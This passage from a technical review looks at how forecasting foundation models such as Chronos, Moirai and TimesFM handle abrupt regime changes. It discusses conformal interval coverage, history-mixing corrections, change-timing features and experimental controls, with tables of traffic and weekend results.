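| Inside | 89.95% | 89.5% |
| Outside | 90.40% | 94.0% |
| Outside | 90.85% | 98.5% |
| Outside | 91.30% | Infinite interval |
| Inside | 91.25% | Infinite interval |

With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, one miss takes nine hits to undo, and the interval becomes infinite only after 23 misses in a row. With a step size of 0.05, three misses are enough, and in this example six infinite intervals follow. *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty* (2025) describes a variant that avoids this choice by combining several step sizes.

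Let $m_T$ be the number of misses in the first $T$ steps. If $\alpha_1=\alpha$ and $\alpha$ is at most one half, then whatever the data do,

$$\Big|\frac{m_T}{T}-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{1-\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

With the values above, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 10,000 steps, coverage is within 1.8 percentage points of 90%, but after 100 steps the formula guarantees nothing. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage, so all the misses could come right after jumps. When Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae stayed close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so this result doesn't show how the method performed in the first days of the crisis.

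Wang and colleagues applied the method to the traffic forecasts whose intervals had missed so many transitions, first with one $\alpha_t$ for all traffic and then with a separate one for each regime. They also tried mixing each sensor's history into the forecasts. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals in transitions, an hour ahead:

| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | One $\alpha_t$ | One $\alpha_t$ per regime | History mixed in | History and one $\alpha_t$ |
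|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| | Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| | Moirai 1.1 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 74.9% |
| METR-LA | Chronos-T5 | 68.2% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| | Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 69.7% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| | Moirai 1.1 | 80.3% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

A single $\alpha_t$ helped little because most of its updates came from free-flowing traffic, where coverage was already close to 90%. Separate values of $\alpha_t$ helped only slightly more. Wang and colleagues conclude that interval width isn't the main problem, since a somewhat wider interval around 40 mph still misses speeds near 15 and 65 mph.

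That conclusion is too strong. A wide enough interval contains both speeds, and the formula above also applies to the sequence of transitions alone, so a separate $\alpha_t$ should eventually reach 90% coverage there. The test may have been too short. With a step size of 0.005, missing 45% of transitions lowers $\alpha_t$ by an average of 0.00175 per transition, so $\alpha_t$ needs at least 57 transitions to fall from 0.1 to zero. The intervals may also have had a maximum width. Wang and colleagues corrected sets of 100 samples per forecast, and an interval between two quantiles of the samples can't extend beyond the lowest and highest samples.

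Chronos-Bolt's intervals may be especially prone to being too narrow, because the model outputs only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues drew samples by interpolating between these quantiles. Unless they also extrapolated, the model's 90% interval was no wider than its 80% interval. The experiment therefore shows that slow, modest widening fails, but not that the intervals were wide enough.

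The separate values also rely on outcome-based regime labels. A usable version would need advance labels and might gain even less.

### A second peak from local history

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the shape of the distribution by replacing some of each model's 100 samples with draws from the lookup of each sensor's past speeds. They replaced more samples when the historical chance of a switch between regimes was higher, so forecasts for reliably free-flowing traffic stayed almost unchanged.

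Mixing in history raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in Bay Area transitions by 16.3 percentage points, closing about 60% of the gap to the lookup itself, which covered 81.7%. For Moirai in the Bay Area, however, it worked no better than a separate $\alpha_t$ for each regime (74.2% against 74.3%).

The corrected intervals were also 50% to 80% wider, so the gain in coverage could come from width alone. Suppose again that the speed in an hour will be 65 mph with probability 0.6 and 18 mph with probability 0.4, and compare three forecasts:

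| Forecast | Range contains the outcome | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Probability spread evenly from 25 to 55 mph | Never | 18.8 |
| Probability spread evenly from 13 to 67 mph | Always | 15.0 |
| 60% on 65 mph and 40% on 18 mph | Always | 11.3 |

The second forecast is 80% wider than the first and still has no peaks, but its range always contains the outcome. The third forecast has the same coverage and a better CRPS. In this example, half of the possible improvement in CRPS comes from width and half from shape. Wang and colleagues measured the correction by coverage, so their results don't show how much the second peak contributed.

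The correction also supplied local information that was missing from the models' 14-hour context windows. A model without data on a road's usual jams has little basis for predicting a peak at 18 mph. Missing information seems a more plausible cause than a limit in the models' output, at least for Moirai and Chronos. According to *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, Moirai predicts a weighted mixture of distributions and Chronos generates forecasts as sequences of discrete tokens. Both formats can represent two peaks. The survey also describes Sundial, which would be a good model to test on transitions because it learns complex distributions without assuming a particular form.

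Wang and colleagues used only ten windows to choose how much history to mix in, but this matters less because results were stable for weights between 0.2 and 0.5. The reliance on local history is a bigger limitation, since a new sensor has none. It also means that the corrected forecast is not zero-shot, although the foundation model still is.

Another way to change the shape is to allow intervals with a gap. In *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, Sun and Yu (2025) run adaptive conformal inference separately for each predicted state, such as day and night, and combine the intervals when several states are likely. For the motorway, this could give 13 to 23 mph and 60 to 70 mph, a total width of 20 mph instead of 57.

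Their results are mixed. On hourly traffic data, the new method covered 92.4% of values with an average width of 7.9, while ordinary adaptive conformal inference covered 90.0% with a width of 27.8. On electricity data, the two methods had similar coverage, but the new method's intervals were three times as wide. These are averages over whole series, so they don't show what happened at the changes. Predicting the right state mattered surprisingly little. On three synthetic datasets, making half of the state labels wrong left coverage unchanged and widened the intervals by only 4% to 11%.

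### Telling the model when the change comes

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied how much a model gains from knowing the time of a change. In their theoretical setting, a series follows one linear rule up to an unknown step and another rule afterwards. For each possible last step $k$ of the old rule, a forecaster can fit the new rule to the data after $k$ and make a prediction $m_k$. The best forecast under squared error is the average of these predictions, weighted by the probability $p_k$ of each step given the data:

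$$\hat y=\sum_k p_k\,m_k$$

Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most foundation models, can approximate this forecast as closely as desired. Their construction has four layers:

1. The first layer computes running totals of the data.
2. The second subtracts the total up to each candidate step, which leaves only the data after it.
3. The last two layers compute the probabilities and the weighted average.

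The network needs roughly one attention head (a component that retrieves information from earlier positions) for each step at which the change might have occurred, or just one if the time of the change is known. The proof covers a single change between linear rules and shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. However, small transformers that the team trained on such series came close to the best possible forecasts. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent a model from adapting to a change.

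Information about the timing of the change also reduced the trained models' errors. At the change, the error of the model that knew the time in advance rose only to the level expected without any data on the new rule. The other models kept applying the old rule, and their errors were almost ten times that level. A model that learned of the change just after it happened caught up one step later, while models without this information needed several more observations.

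To apply the idea to real data, Dudley and colleagues added a feature to every time step that gave its distance from the change, for example −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, or, in another version, sines and cosines of that distance. They tested both versions with TabPFN, the foundation model for tabular data, on disease counts from Thailand between 1980 and 2021. Each episode contained 30 time steps around a change in government policy, and the model forecast three steps ahead. Both versions reduced the MAE by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, which extended into the new regime. The advantage shrank after the change, as the model received more data from the new regime.

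Besides the timing feature, the model received other episodes, which showed how disease counts had developed around earlier policy changes, and an indicator of whether the new policy should raise or lower the count. The version without the timing feature also received both, so the 25% measures the value of timing only for a model already given examples and the expected direction.

The evidence from financial data is weaker. Dudley and colleagues forecast the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 index, with the distance to the nearest US Federal Reserve policy statement as an added input. For both series, the plain distance gave the lowest average error, the sines and cosines came second, and the version without either came last. These averages include all trading days, and the Federal Reserve normally issues only about eight policy statements a year, so the averages don't show whether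 forecasts improved around the statements.

In all of these tests, somebody supplied the time of the change. That is realistic for a new law or a scheduled announcement, but not for an accident on a motorway. A detector can supply the time only after a few values from the new regime have arrived, and by then much of the benefit of knowing it is gone.

Even complete information about a coming event may not be enough. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) simulates data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks in which events change one or more covariates and thereby the target. When models were given the future covariates and the coming event repeated an earlier one, their skill relative to repeating the last value was between 48% and 85%. When the event took the covariates beyond their previous range, skill fell to between −7% and 50%. It fell for every model tested,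 including TimesFM-3 and t0-gamma, even though the effects kept the same direction as in the history. A longer history of events improved the forecasts, especially for unfamiliar events, so information about a change helps more when the history contains similar changes.

*Event Signature Transfer* (Sridhar, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12 real episodes, including Hurricane Harvey and the 2024 US election. Marking the event with a covariate reduced Chronos-2's quantile loss by a median of only 6%, and made three forecasts worse. Adding the response from an earlier, similar event to the forecast reduced the loss by a median of 66%. However, Sridhar and colleagues chose the episodes and the strength and timing of the response already knowing the outcomes. The 66% therefore shows how well an earlier response can fit a later one, and a forecaster who didn't know the outcome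 would do worse.

### Examples of the new regime

Bishi and colleagues offer the clearest test of experience. They tried to repair the failure of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on LargeST-SD weekends, and also trained Graph WaveNet, a neural network for traffic forecasting, on different selections of days:

| Model | Intervention | Weekend MAE (vehicles per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | None | 26.14 |
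| | Test-time adaptation | 27.80 |
| | 48 hours of context instead of 128 | 26.80 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | None | 23.82 |
| | 48 hours of context instead of 128 | 23.11 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |
| | Trained on a smaller set of weekdays | 29.27 |
| | Trained on weekends only | 15.60 |
| | Trained on a small random mix of days | 15.35 |
| Choice by timestamp | Historical average on weekends | 21.57 |

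The smaller set of weekdays, the random mix and the weekend set were all the same size. The weekday model's error was still almost twice the weekend model's, so the cause was the missing weekend regime, not a shortage of data. The result for the random mix shows that the model doesn't need to specialise in weekends, as long as its training data include some.

Test-time adaptation adds a small set of weights to the frozen model and updates them on each context window before the forecast. This adapter made weekend forecasts worse at every horizon, although Bishi and colleagues had predicted that it would remove at least 10% of the weekend failure. The result fits the same explanation, since they had prepared the adapter on weekdays only and most of the context windows contained little weekend traffic.

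The evidence for Chronos-2 is indirect, because nobody trained it further on weekends. Its pretraining data may have included plenty of weekend traffic, and it may have lacked only a recent example, which a context window of a full week (672 steps) would have included. Bishi and colleagues shortened the window but didn't lengthen it. If a longer window removed the failure, the cause would be missing information in the context, and no further training would be necessary.

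Choosing the model by timestamp avoids the failure but does not fix it. On validation data, Chronos-2 was best on weekdays and the historical average was best on weekends, so Bishi and colleagues used each on those days. This reduced the error over the whole test period to 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone, although Graph WaveNet trained on all days was still better at 18.50. The method works because one can tell from the calendar which regime is coming, so it does not help with an unannounced jump.

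Further training of the foundation model is the most direct test of the experience explanation, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether it would help at traffic transitions. In the Texas power forecasts, training on a year of local data more than halved TimesFM's average errors, but this is little evidence about its performance at abrupt changes. *SWIFT* (2026) cites evidence that further training makes Chronos-2 worse on some datasets, and warns that repeated updates during use can accumulate errors when recent data are noisy or unrepresentative.

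### Checking for costs in other segments

The weekend adapter reduced the pinball loss by 13.1% on weekday validation data but raised it by 8.3% on weekends. Over a full week, the loss would fall by roughly 6%, so a tester who looked only at the overall score would have recommended the adapter even though it made weekend forecasts worse.

The opposite mistake is to look only at the segment the correction was meant to improve. To avoid both mistakes, the tester can report the change in error for every segment and its share of the windows. If a correction lowers the error by 5 in the 4% of windows with changes and raises it by 0.3 in all others, the average rises by 0.088. Some users would accept that trade-off, but they need to know about it. For corrected intervals, the tester should also report coverage and width in each segment. Wang and colleagues argue that mixing in history does no harm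 in free-flowing traffic because it replaces hardly any samples there. That is plausible, and comparing coverage and width in free-flowing traffic before and after the correction would confirm it.

*Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from a foundation model's recent errors and corrects its next forecasts. Across five models and eight datasets, the method reduced squared error by an average of 6.3% and helped in 36 of the 40 combinations. One component keeps the corrections from changing too quickly. At the steps where the series changed most, this component's effect on squared error ranged from a 0.5% reduction to a 0.9% increase, depending on the dataset. That test compares two versions of the correction, so it doesn't show whether corrected forecasts are better than uncorrected ones at those steps. Dai and colleagues leave data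 with abrupt structural shifts to future work.

A tester should choose the settings of a correction on different events from those used to test it, and compare it with a control that lacks only the supposed remedy:

| Explanation | Correction | What else could explain a gain | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shape | Mixing in local history | Wider intervals, more information about the road | Samples with one peak and the same mean and spread |
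| Missing information | Distance to the change | An extra feature that helps for other reasons | Distance to a randomly chosen step |
| No experience | Training on weekends | A different amount of training data | The same amount of weekday data |

Bishi and colleagues' result is the easiest to interpret because they ran the control in the last row. The best test of the explanation that intervals are too narrow is to widen the original ones by 50% to 80% without changing anything else. If Chronos-Bolt then covered about 71% of Bay Area transitions, the second peak would have added nothing to coverage.
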